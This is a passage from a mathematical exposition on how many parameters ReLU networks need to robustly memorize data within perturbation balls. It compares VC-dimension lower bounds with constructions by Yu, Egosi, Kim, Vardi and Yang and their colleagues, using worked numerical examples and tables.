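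Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that if s polynomial inequalities of degree at most D in P parameters determine the label, the VC dimension is at most 2P log₂(8eDs). Here the number of inequalities is exponential in U, so its logarithm is proportional to U, and the VC dimension is O(PU). Each unit has its own bias parameter, so U is at most P and the VC dimension is O(P²).

This calculation is for one fixed architecture, but the lower bounds on P allow a different architecture for each dataset. At most about 2^P choices of layer widths give a network with P parameters. Allowing all of them adds at most a term of order P to the VC dimension, which remains O(P²).

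Bartlett and colleagues count one weight for each connection in the network's graph, so missing connections cost nothing. The resulting lower bounds therefore also hold for the nonzero count. (Allowing any pattern of connections adds a term of order P log(P + d), which is smaller than P² unless d is exponentially large in P.)

### Why the method stops at √(Nd)

Kim and colleagues explain that raising the lower bound beyond √(Nd) would require shattering more than order Nd points, whereas their construction shatters at most d per pair of balls. Other arrangements of the target points could add at most one point per pair, because a hyperplane separates any two balls that don't overlap, and half-spaces in d dimensions can shatter at most d + 1 points.

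Using the balls in larger groups doesn't help much either. Whatever the arrangement, the target points with one label are exactly those inside a union of at most N balls. Such unions have VC dimension O(Nd log N) by a standard result. A proof that uses only the network's correctness on the balls and the O(P²) bound on its VC dimension can therefore give a lower bound on P of at most √(Nd log N), which improves on the current bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

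The O(P²) bound on the VC dimension cannot be improved in general. Bartlett and colleagues show that some ReLU networks with depth proportional to P have VC dimension proportional to P². A stronger lower bound on the parameter count for networks of arbitrary depth must therefore use something other than the size of the largest shattered set, as the argument about the first layer does.

Yang and Yang cite a 1997 result by Eduardo Sontag that networks able to shatter *every* set of N points, not just one, need Ω(N) parameters. This bound is larger than √(Nd) when N > d, and it holds even without perturbation balls. But it can't apply to data whose spread is only polynomially larger than the smallest distance between points, because the networks of Vardi and colleagues are again counterexamples. The datasets of Kim and colleagues span a distance of only about d²N, so their bound doesn't depend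 on extreme spread.

### Cubes

For the ℓp distances, Kim and colleagues obtain the same kind of bound with ρ^p in place of ρ². A target point is at distance (k − 1)^(1/p) from its training point, and ε is k^(1/p), so a pair of balls controls 1/(1 − ρ^p) labels, up to a maximum of d. At ρ = 0.9 this is 10 labels in ℓ1 and 5 in ℓ2, and for large p the advantage over plain memorization disappears. In ℓ∞ the training points are 2 apart and every target point is at distance 1 from its training point, so the construction would need ρ = 1.

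Li and colleagues state the √(Nd) bound for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but they rely on a theorem for ℓ2. Its proof doesn't extend directly to ℓ∞, because two cubes that don't overlap can always be separated by a threshold on one coordinate. In d dimensions, such thresholds can split k target points in at most 2kd ways, whereas shattering the points requires 2^k. For d = 3,072, a pair of cubes can therefore control at most 16 labels, compared with 3,072 for a pair of ℓ2 balls at a ratio close enough to 1. A proof of the √(Nd) bound for cubes would have to do more than consider each pair separately.

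### What shallow networks need

The bound O(P²) is generous to shallow networks, because for depth L the VC dimension is only O(PL log P). Combining this with the number of target points in the construction of Kim and colleagues gives

P · L · log P = Ω(N · min{1/(1 − ρ²), d}).

This inequality is a deduction from two published theorems. For a fixed depth, it implies that P must be at least of order N · min{1/(1 − ρ²), d}, up to a logarithmic factor. Near ρ = 1, a network of fixed depth therefore needs Ω̃(Nd) parameters, whereas the four-layer network that Gao and colleagues cite fits the points alone with O(N) parameters. Fitting the balls rather than just the points thus multiplies the number of parameters needed by about d, up to logarithms. When the depth is unrestricted, the VC argument only shows a factor of √d.

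At the same ratios, the inequality implies that any network with only about √(Nd) parameters must also have depth L of order √(Nd), up to logarithms, so its average layer can have only a few parameters. Halving the depth would roughly double the number of parameters needed.

Gao and colleagues conclude from their capacity theorem that wider networks are "in some sense necessary" for robustness. The theorem alone doesn't require more width, because more depth can also increase the VC dimension. But if the depth is fixed and N is at least d, the inequality implies that the width must be at least of order √(Nd) near ρ = 1, up to logarithmic factors, because a network of width W and fixed depth has only on the order of Wd + W² parameters.

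Bartlett and colleagues also account for where the parameters are, by replacing L in their bound with the average number of layers from a parameter's own layer through the output layer, counting both. This average is close to 1 if most parameters are near the output and of order L if most are near the input. A deep network with nearly all its weights in the last few layers therefore has a VC dimension similar to that of a shallow one, and close to ρ = 1 it also needs about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

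## Networks with one detector per training point

The lower bounds show which networks are too small, but not what size is enough for every dataset. The most direct way to guarantee success is to give each training point a detector, a group of units that measures how far the input lies outside that point's ball. Yu and colleagues built such a network for ℓ∞, where the balls are cubes, and it works for every ratio below 1 and any number of labels. Explicit formulas compute its weights from the data, so it needs no training. By contrast, deciding whether a network with just two hidden units can robustly memorize a given dataset is NP-hard.

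### What a detector computes

Let x(j) be the jth coordinate of the input x. The input lies in the cube around xᵢ when every x(j) is within μ of xᵢ(j). Where a coordinate differs by more than μ, call the remainder the excess in that coordinate, max(0, |x(j) − xᵢ(j)| − μ). The detector for point i starts from the label and subtracts a multiple of the total excess:

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ − yᵢ/(2ε − 2μ) · (sum over all j of max(0, |x(j) − xᵢ(j)| − μ)).

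Two ReLU units compute each excess exactly. One returns max(0, x(j) − xᵢ(j) − μ) and the other returns max(0, xᵢ(j) − x(j) − μ). At most one of them is positive.

Inside the cube around xᵢ, every excess is 0, so Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ. Outside it, at least one excess is positive, so Eᵢ(x) is less than yᵢ.

On cubes with a different label, Eᵢ is at most 0. Suppose x lies in the cube around xₖ, where yₖ ≠ yᵢ. The training points xᵢ and xₖ differ by at least 2ε in some coordinate j. Since x(j) is within μ of xₖ(j), x(j) is at least 2ε − μ away from xᵢ(j), and the excess in this coordinate is at least 2ε − 2μ. The detector therefore subtracts at least yᵢ.

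The network outputs the largest of 0 and the N detector values. If x lies in the cube around xₛ, detector s gives yₛ, detectors of other points with the same label give at most yₛ, and detectors of points with other labels give at most 0, so the output is yₛ, as required. Cubes with the same label may overlap, because taking the maximum counts their label only once.

A network can omit the detectors for one class. If we subtract 1 from every label and add it back at the output, the detectors for class 1 become zero everywhere. For the dataset of basis vectors and the origin, with label 1 at the basis vectors and label 2 at the origin, one detector is then enough. The theorem of Yu and colleagues uses all N detectors.

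### Why the slopes grow near ρ = 1

Take the points 0 and 1 on a line, with labels 1 and 2, and let μ = 0.4. Then ε = ½ and ρ = 0.8, and the two detectors are

E₁(x) = 1 − 5·max(0, |x| − 0.4) and E₂(x) = 2 − 10·max(0, |x − 1| − 0.4).

Up to x = 0.4, E₁ is 1 on its ball and E₂ is at most 0. From 0.4 to 0.6, E₁ falls from 1 to 0 while E₂ rises from 0 to 2. Their maximum dips to ⅔ near x = 0.467, then rises to 2 at x = 0.6, where the second ball begins. The dip doesn't matter because it lies between the balls.

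As μ grows, the detectors have less room to change:

| μ | ρ | Gap between the balls | Slope of E₁ | Slope of E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.499 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 500 | 1,000 |

In general, the slope is yᵢ/(2ε(1 − ρ)), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The largest weight in the network is of order C/(ε(1 − ρ)), plus a term for the largest coordinate in the data.

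As in the earlier example with two points on a line, any network with exact outputs must have a slope of at least 1/(2ε(1 − ρ)) somewhere between the balls. This doesn't require large individual weights, because extra depth of order log(1/(1 − ρ)) can replace them. For example, ten successive layers that each double a value multiply it by 1,024.

### Arranging the detectors in layers

Yu and colleagues place the detectors one after another, with two hidden layers each. Every detector needs the original input, so d units in each layer pass it on. A ReLU would set negative coordinates to zero, so the first layer adds to each coordinate a constant B large enough to make it positive throughout the cubes. Later layers can then copy x(j) + B and account for B in their biases.

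The first of the two layers for point i has 3d + 1 units. Two units per coordinate compute the excesses, d units carry the input, and one carries M, the largest detector value so far. The second layer has d + 2 units: d carry the input, one carries M, and one computes max(0, Eᵢ − M). The next layer adds this last value to M, which gives the larger of M and Eᵢ.

Handling N points takes 2N hidden layers, and the output layer adds the last two values. The network therefore has width 3d + 1 and depth 2N + 1. When the ratio is above ½ and there are more than d points, the first layer must have at least d units, so this width is within a factor of about three of the minimum.

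### Its size for 50,000 small images

For N = 50,000 colour images with d = 3,072 coordinates, the network has 100,001 layers, and its widest layers have 9,217 units. The formula of Yu and colleagues, (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2, gives about 1.84 billion nonzero parameters, or about 12 for each of the 153.6 million numbers in the training set.

The formula appears to overcount. It includes 8d parameters for the 2d units that compute the excesses of one point, but each unit has one weight and one bias, so together they have 4d. Counting this way gives 8d + 5 parameters for each point after the first, or about 1.23 billion in total. The growth rate is still O(Nd).

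Kim and colleagues give the full parameter count as O(Nd²). The construction's 100,000 hidden layers alternate between 9,217 and 3,074 units, which gives about 2.8 trillion parameters. If every hidden layer had the full width of 9,217 units, the count would be about 8.5 trillion.

### Other distances and narrower networks

The earlier construction of Li and colleagues handles two labels and ratios ρ below ½. For data within distance 1 of the origin, it has O(Nd log(d/μ)) nonzero parameters, plus N times a power of log(N/μ). This count rises as μ shrinks, but the rise is avoidable because a network built for a larger radius also works for any smaller one. The detectors of Yu and colleagues remove the logarithms, the restriction to two labels and the limit on ρ.

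Their construction also extends to ℓ1 with O(Nd) nonzero parameters. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and two ReLU units compute each absolute value exactly. The detector first adds up these absolute differences, then subtracts a multiple of the amount by which the total exceeds a threshold between μ and ε.

A ReLU network can't exactly compute a detector based on ℓ2 distance, because the distance requires a sum of squares and the network's output is piecewise linear. The network can reproduce the flat faces of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, but ℓ2 balls are curved everywhere.

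An approximation is good enough, because the detector only has to distinguish two kinds of input. Those in the ball around xᵢ have a squared distance of at most μ² from xᵢ, and those in balls with other labels have one of at least (2ε − μ)². The gap between these values is

(2ε − μ)² − μ² = 4ε²(1 − ρ).

The total error across all d squares must fit within this gap, so the network must approximate each square more accurately as d grows or ρ approaches 1.

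A standard way to approximate t² for t between 0 and 1 uses the tent function g, which rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = ½ and falls back to 0 at t = 1. The series

t − g(t)/4 − g(g(t))/16 − g(g(g(t)))/64 − …

converges to t². With k tent terms, the error is at most 4^−(k+1), so one more application of g makes the result four times as accurate. A network can cap each coordinate difference at 2ε and divide it by 2ε before squaring. The cap changes nothing inside the ball, and any difference that reaches it already puts the input far enough away. For d = 3,072, keeping the total error below half the gap takes 6 tent terms at ρ = 0.5 and 11 at ρ = 0.999.

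This explains the depth in a theorem by Egosi and colleagues. For ℓ2 balls, their network has width d + 6 and depth O(Nd·log(d/(1 − ρ))), and it works for every ratio ρ below 1, however widely the data are spread. It is narrower than 3d + 1 because it processes one coordinate at a time. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, which don't require computing squares, the width falls to d + 4 and the depth to O(Nd).

For cubes, a width of d + 4 can come from using d units for the input, one for the largest detector value so far, one for the sum of excesses so far, and two for the excess in the current coordinate. The smaller width makes the network much deeper. With one layer per coordinate of each training point, the 50,000 images would require more than 150 million layers. Each layer has to carry the input, so the nonzero count grows like Nd² instead of Nd.

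| Construction | Balls | Ratios | Width | Nonzero parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2, ℓ∞; two labels | below ½ | Õ(Nd) | Õ(Nd) |
| Yu and colleagues | ℓ∞ | below 1 | 3d + 1 | O(Nd) |
| Yu and colleagues | ℓ1 | below 1 | O(d) | O(Nd) |
| Yu and colleagues | ℓ2 | below 1 | O(d) | Õ(Nd) |
| Egosi and colleagues | ℓ2 | below 1 | d + 6 | Õ(Nd²), from width and depth |

In outline, Egosi and colleagues add the detectors together instead of taking their maximum. A plain sum would count a label twice wherever two balls with that label overlap, which their definition of separation allows. A running maximum avoids this double counting and needs only one unit to carry its value.

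### Comparing distances instead of measuring them

Squares are necessary in ℓ2 only because each detector tests one ball on its own. They cancel when a network compares distances. The squared distance from x to xᵢ is

‖x‖² − (2x·xᵢ − ‖xᵢ‖²),

where x·xᵢ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every training point, so the nearest one has the largest value of 2x·xᵢ − ‖xᵢ‖². This value is linear in x, up to a constant, and a network can compute it exactly.

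For any ρ below 1, the training point nearest to an input in the ball around xᵢ has the same label as xᵢ. The input is at most μ away from xᵢ, while points with other labels are at least 2ε − μ away, which is more than μ. With two labels, the network can compute one linear function per training point, take the maximum in each class, and subtract one maximum from the other. The sign of the result is correct on every ball. The network does this exactly with O(Nd) nonzero parameters, and the number of units doesn't depend on ρ.

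Such a network can also be shallow, with depth proportional to log N, because it can compute all N linear values in parallel and find the two maxima by repeated pairwise comparison. At ratios close enough to 1, by the VC-dimension argument, a network of this depth needs Ω̃(Nd) parameters. The comparison network therefore has the fewest nonzero parameters possible for its depth at these ratios, up to logarithmic factors.

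### Keeping the weights bounded

With two labels, −1 and +1, the sign of the output can stand for the label. The output then doesn't have to reach its full value at the edge of each ball, so it can change gradually. Yu and colleagues use this in a second construction for ℓ∞. Let x_w be the training point nearest to x. Their network computes

f(x) = y_w · max(0, 1 − ‖x − x_w‖/ε),

where ‖·‖ is the ℓ∞ distance. The output is +1 or −1 at each training point and shrinks steadily to 0 at distance ε. Its sign is correct everywhere closer than ε, so the same network, with the same weights, works for every ρ below 1. The network with exact outputs needs new weights whenever ρ increases.

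The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the distance between two inputs. Two training points with outputs −1 and +1 are 2ε apart, so no function that fits the labels can have a constant below 2/(2ε) = 1/ε. The function f attains this minimum. For a radius μ, Yu and colleagues require a constant of at most 1/μ, which keeps the sign correct at every distance below μ from a training point. This condition limits how fast the output may change everywhere, while robust memorization restricts the output only inside the balls.

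In the example with points 0 and 1, now labelled −1 and +1, the slope is 2 for every radius. Near the edge of the first ball, at x = 0.499, the output is only −0.002. The sign is right, but a numerical error larger than 0.002 could reverse it. A final layer that multiplies the output by 1/(1 − ρ) and clips it to [−1, +1] would restore the exact labels but also bring back the steep slope.

For the ℓ∞ distance, the network has to compute the largest coordinate difference, which takes about log₂ d rounds of pairwise comparisons with two layers each. The sum of excesses doesn't work because moving all d coordinates by the same small amount changes the ℓ∞ distance by that amount but can change the sum by d times as much. The comparisons take only O(d) nonzero parameters per training point. Most of the parameters are used to carry the input through the additional layers, which raises the total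 to O(Nd log d).

The network has width O(d) and N(2⌈log₂ d⌉ + 5) + 1 hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the 50,000 images, this is 1,450,001 hidden layers, about 14.5 times as many as before. In return, the weights stay on the order of the largest coordinate plus 1/ε, however close ρ is to 1. Yu and colleagues leave open how to extend the construction to more than two labels.

### Networks with one hidden layer

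All these networks have many layers, but robust memorization doesn't require depth. Yu and colleagues show that networks of depth 2, with a single hidden layer, are sufficient at every ρ below 1 if their width is unrestricted. Some continuous function equals the correct label on every ball, and by the universal approximation theorem, a network of this kind can approximate it with error less than ½ on the region containing the data. The label nearest the network's output is then correct throughout every ball. The proof gives no bound on the width.

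Taking the label nearest to the output matters because a network with one hidden layer can't always output exact labels. Each unit bends the output along an entire hyperplane, so an output that is exactly constant on every ball would need all these hyperplanes to miss every ball, and some arrangements of the data make that impossible. Adding a second hidden layer solves this. Yu and colleagues convert nearest-label outputs into exact ones with a staircase function that needs 2C units and at most 6C parameters.

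According to a cited result, N hidden units are enough for plain memorization at depth 2. They are not always enough when the network must fit a ball around each point. The counterexample needs at least five labels and more than nine points, placed at 1, 2, 3, …, N on a line. The first three labels are 1, 3 and 5, and the rest alternate between 2 and 4. The radius is 0.4, so ρ = 0.8.

On the stretch from point 4, with label 2, to point 5, with label 4, the output must be below 2.5 at 4.4 and above 3.5 at 4.6, so its slope is at least 5 somewhere in between. From 4 to 4.4 the output must stay between 1.5 and 2.5, so its average slope there is at most 2.5, and the same limit applies from 4.6 to 5. The slope must therefore change at least once before the steep part and once after it. On a line, each hidden unit can change the slope at only one place, so every such stretch needs two units of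 its own.

There are N − 4 of these stretches, so the network needs at least 2(N − 4) units, or 99,992 for N = 50,000. The balls roughly double the required width in this example. This part of the argument holds in any dimension, because the points can lie on a line in a larger space.

For some datasets, no depth-2 network of any width fits the data with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. Yu and colleagues prove this with a dataset in which the origin has label +1 and the basis vectors have label −1. Here ε = ½, so the smallest possible constant is 2. The output must fall by 2 over the distance of 1 from the origin to each basis vector, so it has to fall at the maximum rate along the whole segment.

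This determines the output at every x whose coordinates all lie between 0 and ½. If x(k) is the largest coordinate, x is at ℓ∞ distance x(k) from the origin and 1 − x(k) from eₖ. These distances add up to 1, so f(x) must equal 1 − 2x(k). In three or more dimensions, this function bends where x(1) and x(2) are equal and larger than all other coordinates, and the bend stops where x(3) becomes larger than both. A depth-2 network cannot produce such a bend, because each hidden unit bends the output along a whole hyperplane.

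Slightly relaxing the limit on the Lipschitz constant doesn't remove the difficulty. Using shifted copies of the same dataset, Yu and colleagues show that 4d hidden units per copy are enough for robust memorization at every ρ below 1. But keeping the Lipschitz constant at or below 1/μ requires at least d(d − 1)/2 units per copy once ρ is close enough to 1, because every pair of coordinates needs its own unit. For d = 3,072, that is at least 4.7 million units per copy, compared with the 12,288 that are enough without the Lipschitz limit.

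## Indexing grid cells when the balls are small

A network with a separate detector for each of the N training points has at least N parameters, however small the balls are. Fitting the points alone takes only about √N parameters, because one weight can hold the labels of many points in its binary digits. Kim and colleagues showed that the same method works for balls if the robustness ratio is very small. For somewhat larger ratios, it still uses fewer than N parameters, but the guarantee is weaker.

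### Storing many labels in one weight

Older constructions used at least one parameter per point. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, for example, showed in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) that two hidden layers of 2√N units each can fit N points. This network has only 4√N hidden units, but there are 4N weights between its two hidden layers. A 2020 construction lowered the parameter count to the order of N^(2/3), and Vardi and colleagues then reached √N, up to logarithmic factors. Their network works in three stages:

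1. **Projection.** A single unit computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, which gives every training point a position on a line. The weights are large enough to keep these positions at least 2 apart, so they still differ after rounding down to integers.
2. **Selection.** The construction divides the points, in order of position, into about √N groups of about √N points. Each group has two large integers among the network's weights. One lists the group's rounded positions in binary, one after another, and the other lists the labels in the same order. For an input at position x, the selection layers output x and the two integers of its group.
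3. **Lookup.** The remaining layers extract one position and one label at a time from the two integers. If the extracted position matches x, they add the label to the output.

Selection takes about three layers per group, and lookup takes layers in proportion to the number of digits in a list. With G groups, the depth therefore grows like G + N/G, up to logarithmic factors, which is smallest at G = √N. The width stays at 12 because the layers only have to carry x, the output so far and what remains of the two integers.

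If the spread of the data and the number of labels are at most polynomial in N, the exact count is O(√(N log N)), which exceeds the lower bound of Ω(√N) by a factor of √(log N). Vardi and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable when the number of labels grows like a power of N.

### A lookup with four points

Suppose the projection places four training points at 1.2, 4.6, 9.3 and 14.1, with labels 2, 3, 1 and 2. We use four binary digits for each rounded position and two for each label.

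| Group | Rounded positions | Position list | Labels | Label list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 0001 0100 = 20 | 2, 3 | 10 11 = 11 |
| 2 | 9, 14 | 1001 1110 = 158 | 1, 2 | 01 10 = 6 |

For the input at 9.3, the selection layers output the integers of group 2, which are 158 and 6. The first four binary digits of 158 are 1001, or 9. Since 9.3 lies between 9 and 10, this entry matches, and the network adds the first label, 01, to its output. The next four digits are 1110, or 14, which doesn't match. The final output is 1, as required.

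The network extracts the binary digits of t by repeatedly applying the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and which is also used to approximate squares. After i applications, the graph is a zigzag that falls where the ith digit of t is 1 and rises where it is 0. To find the digit, the network evaluates the zigzag at two nearby values and subtracts the result at the larger value from the result at the smaller one. A ReLU replaces a negative difference with 0, and a fixed multiplier turns a positive difference into 1.

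For the label list 6, or 0110, the two starting values are 6/16 + 1/64 and 6/16 + 1/32:

| Tent applications | First value | Second value | Difference | Multiplier | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78125 | 0.8125 | −0.03125 | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 4 | 0 |

### Why the weights need so many digits

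With 50,000 training images and ten labels, the construction has about 883 groups of 57 images. A label takes four binary digits, so each label list has 228. If the images have 3,072 coordinates and the largest distance from the origin is ten times the smallest distance between two images, a position takes 45 binary digits, so each position list has 2,565. Both kinds of list exceed the 53 significant binary digits of a standard double-precision number.

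Rounding the lists would destroy the information in them. Each application of the tent function doubles the difference between two nearby values, so an error in the 50th digit grows as large as the values themselves after about 50 applications. Yang and Yang warn that such constructions may be sensitive to numerical errors.

Any construction with this few parameters needs long weights. If a network has P parameters with B binary digits each, its weights hold PB digits, so one architecture can compute at most 2^(PB) different functions. There are 2^N ways to give N points one of two labels, and each labelling needs a different function. PB must therefore be at least N, so a network with about √N parameters needs about √N digits in each. Allowing the architecture to vary adds a term of order P log P to PB. With 16-bit weights, 50,000 points need at least 3,125 parameters, about 14 times √N.

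Vardi and colleagues come close to this limit for every B up to √N. They split the data into N/B² subsets of B² points and build a separate lookup for each. A lookup for B² points has about B parameters with about B digits each. The chained lookups have Õ(N/B) parameters in total. Each lookup outputs 0 for points outside its subset, so the network can add up their outputs. Using more than √N digits per weight would not reduce the parameter count further, because the O(P²) bound on the VC dimension holds even for weights with infinitely many digits.

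### Trading depth for width

Vardi and colleagues' networks are extremely deep. Yang and Yang make them shallower by extracting several list entries at once. For entries with T digits, T layers can extract γ entries together if each layer handles γ digits, which takes on the order of 2^γ units. The width W is then of order 2^γ and the depth L is of order √(NT/γ)/2^γ.

For points in a ball of radius 1 that are at least δ apart, with a fixed number of coordinates, their networks satisfy

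W² · L² · log W = O(N · (log(1/δ) + log C)).

For a fixed number of labels C, W²L² therefore grows at most like N log(1/δ). Doubling the width slightly more than halves the depth.

Vardi and colleagues also have a shallower version, which places N/L² narrow lookups side by side, each for L² points. It needs more width than the networks of Yang and Yang. For a million points and depth 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, it has width 100 and about 1,000,000 parameters, while Yang and Yang's has width 10 and about 10,000 parameters. Because the lookups don't interact, most of the wider network's parameters are zero, and only about 10,000 are nonzero.

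Yang and Yang also prove that W²L² must be at least of order N log C/(log N + log C). When C and 1/δ both grow like powers of N, this bound is of order N, and their construction matches it if its width also grows like a power of N. With only two labels, a logarithmic gap remains between the construction and the lower bound.

These savings need a finite set of labels. If the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, the network must be able to produce an N-dimensional set of output combinations, which requires at least N parameters. W²L must then be at least of order N, no matter how far apart the points are.

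### What happens when the input moves

In the four-point example, suppose a perturbation moves the input from 9.3 to 8.7. The selection layers multiply the integers of group 2 by a factor that is 1 from 9 to 15 and falls linearly to 0 over a distance of ½ on either side. At 8.7 the factor is 0.4, so the layers output 63.2 and 2.4 instead of 158 and 6. The extracted positions are then 3 and 15. Neither matches 8.7, so the network outputs 0, which isn't one of the labels.

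A very small change to the original data can cause such a move, because the projection greatly stretches distances. To guarantee that N points stay at least 2 apart on a line, Vardi and colleagues scale by 2N²√(πd)/δ. If the closest two points have different labels, then δ = 2ε, and a ball with robustness ratio ρ covers an interval of length 2N²√(πd)·ρ on the line. An entry matches only on an interval of length 1. For 50,000 small colour images, the ball can fit into this interval only if ρ is below about 2·10⁻¹², and even then it may extend past one end if its centre is too close to that end.

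### Giving every ball its own cell

Kim and colleagues reduce the stretching by projecting the data to m dimensions instead of one, where m is of order log N. They scale the projected data so that points with different labels are at least √m apart. When ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), the balls then have radius at most 1/(4N).

If we divide the m-dimensional space into cubes with side 1, two points in the same cube are less than √m apart, so no cube contains points with different labels. But a ball may cross the wall of its cube, and then no single cube determines its label. Shifting the data relative to the grid solves this problem.

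A suitable shift always exists, and we can find it one coordinate at a time. In each coordinate, we want all N points to be at least 1/(3N) from the nearest wall. Each point is too close to a wall for a fraction 2/(3N) of the possible shifts, so at most two thirds of the shifts fail for some point, and any other shift works. Since the balls have radius at most 1/(4N), each ball is then at least 1/(12N) from the walls.

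This step is why the limit on ρ contains N. If the points are spread evenly between two walls, every shift leaves at least one of them within 1/(2N) of a wall, so a single grid of this size can't handle balls with a larger radius.

After the shift, the network rounds every coordinate down and combines the results into one integer,

index = R^(m−1)·⌊z₁⌋ + R^(m−2)·⌊z₂⌋ + … + ⌊z_m⌋,

where R is an integer at least as large as every coordinate. The rounded coordinates act like the digits of a number in base R, so different cells have different indices.

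For example, with four points in a plane (N = 4, m = 2), points with different labels must be at least √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and the balls have radius 1/16. The shift subtracts 0.7 from the first coordinate and adds 0.2 to the second. With R = 3, the index is the second rounded coordinate plus three times the first.

| Point | Label | Before the shift | After the shift | Cell | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
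| A | 1 | (0.97, 1.30) | (0.27, 1.50) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| B | 2 | (2.40, 0.52) | (1.70, 0.72) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| C | 3 | (2.95, 2.05) | (2.25, 2.25) | (2, 2) | 8 |
| D | 1 | (1.20, 2.60) | (0.50, 2.80) | (0, 2) | 2 |

Before the shift, the balls around A and C cross cell walls. Afterwards, all four balls lie inside their cells, so rounding gives every input in a ball the same index as its centre. The network then has to map the indices 1, 2, 3 and 8 to the labels 1, 1, 2 and 3. This is ordinary memorization and can be done with the lookup of Vardi and colleagues.

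Rounding down is discontinuous, so a ReLU network can only approximate it, with a steep ramp next to each integer and exact values everywhere else. The ramps must fit into the gap of 1/(12N) to stay out of the balls. Kim and colleagues give the ramps a width of 1/(4N), which appears to be too wide, but correcting this only changes constants. The rounding takes O(log R) layers.

The grid also removes the original lookup's requirement that even points with the same label be some distance apart, because such points share an entry if they fall in the same cell.

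### What the small-ball result covers

The complete network has Õ(√N) parameters, plus a term of order d log N for the first layer. Fitting the points alone already requires Ω(√N) parameters, so robust fitting also requires Θ̃(√N) when ρ is at most 1/(5N√d) and d is at most of order √N.

The condition on d is restrictive for images. With d = 3,072, the first-layer term is larger than √N unless there are more than 9.4 million training points.

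The balls in this range are also extremely small. For 50,000 such images, the limit on ρ is about 7.2·10⁻⁸. Storing a coordinate of size ε as a 32-bit floating-point number can cause a rounding error of up to about 6·10⁻⁸ times ε, nearly the radius of the largest ball allowed. The result therefore shows that the parameter count doesn't have to jump as soon as the radius is positive, but it doesn't cover perturbations of practical interest.

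### Memorizing larger balls in groups

When the ratio ρ is above 1/(5N√d), there may be no shift that keeps all N balls inside their cells. But by the same argument with n in place of N, there is a shift that works for n of the balls whenever ρ is at most 1/(5n√d). Kim and colleagues therefore divide the points into groups and give each group its own shift, index and lookup. The subnetworks for the groups run one after another, much like the chained lookups for weights with few digits.

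While the network processes one group, balls from other groups may cross cell walls, as long as none with a different label enters a cell that the current group occupies. For ratios up to 1/(5√d), cells can be small enough to keep out balls with different labels and still large enough to hold a ball.

The parameter count follows from the group size. Taking the largest possible groups gives n = 1/(5√d·ρ). There are N/n groups, and each needs Õ(√n) parameters, so the total is

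(N/n) · √n = N/√n = √5 · N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2),

up to logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues state the result as Õ(N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2)), again leaving out the term for the first layer.

At ρ = 1/(5N√d), all points fit into one group, and the formula N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) gives √(N/5), which agrees with the result for smaller balls. At ρ = 1/(5√d), each point is its own group, and the formula gives N/√5. The count therefore rises continuously from order √N to order N.

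Smaller groups require more parameters in total but fewer digits per weight, because their lists are shorter. A group of n points needs weights with about √n digits. Multiplying this by the N/√n parameters gives N digits in total at every ratio, which is the minimum for storing N labels, up to logarithmic factors. The next table gives the orders of magnitude for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, leaving out logarithmic factors, constants other than the 5 in the group size, and the first-layer term.

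| ρ | Points per group | Groups | Parameters | Digits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2·10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 224 | 224 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,609 | 14 | 832 | 60 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 361 | 139 | 2,632 | 19 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 36 | 1,386 | 8,323 | 6 |
| 0.0036 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 |

### The inputs that remain misclassified

In this middle range, Kim and colleagues guarantee only the weaker η condition, which limits the share of each ball that the network gets wrong. They can make η as small as they like, but not zero.

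The errors come from the ramps that replace exact rounding. Suppose a different shift, used while processing point B from the table above, places the ball around D across the wall between cells (0, 2) and (1, 2), which have indices 2 and 5. Because the network is continuous, the computed index must pass through every value between 2 and 5, including 3, the index of B's cell. In a thin slice of D's ball, the lookup for B therefore returns label 2, although the whole ball should have label 1.

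A steeper ramp makes the slice thinner and reduces η, but it can't remove the slice, because the index still takes every value between 2 and 5. The robust training error may therefore not fall.

Random testing would probably miss such a slice. If the slice makes up a billionth of the ball, a million random inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. An attacker who knows the weights can find it much more easily. The slice lies along a flat wall whose position follows from the projection and the shift, so the attacker can calculate how to move the input onto it. Because the wall passes through the ball, the perturbation needed is smaller than μ.

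Kim and colleagues point out that threshold units would remove the error. A threshold unit outputs 1 when its input is above some value and 0 otherwise. Because its output can jump, a network that combines threshold units with ReLU units can round exactly. An input near a wall then gets the index of the cell on one side or the other, never a value in between. The parameter count remains Õ(N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2)), and the network is correct on every ball. But a threshold unit has derivative zero everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradient-based training can't adjust the weights that feed into it. With ReLU units alone and no errors allowed, the best known count in this range is Õ(N + d). Egosi and colleagues achieve it by projecting the data to a number of dimensions logarithmic in N and then using one detector per training point, so the width of their networks is also only logarithmic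 in N.

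## The bounds over the whole range of the ratio

The lower bounds from the first layer's width and from the VC dimension hold at the same time, so Kim and colleagues add them into one bound for every ratio between 0 and 1:

P = Ω((ρ²·min(N, d) + 1)·d + √N·min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d)).

The first term counts the entries of the first weight matrix, and the second comes from the VC dimension. At large ratios, the first term is usually larger. With d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the second term exceeds it only when there are more than about 5·10¹⁰ training points.

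### One table for ℓ2

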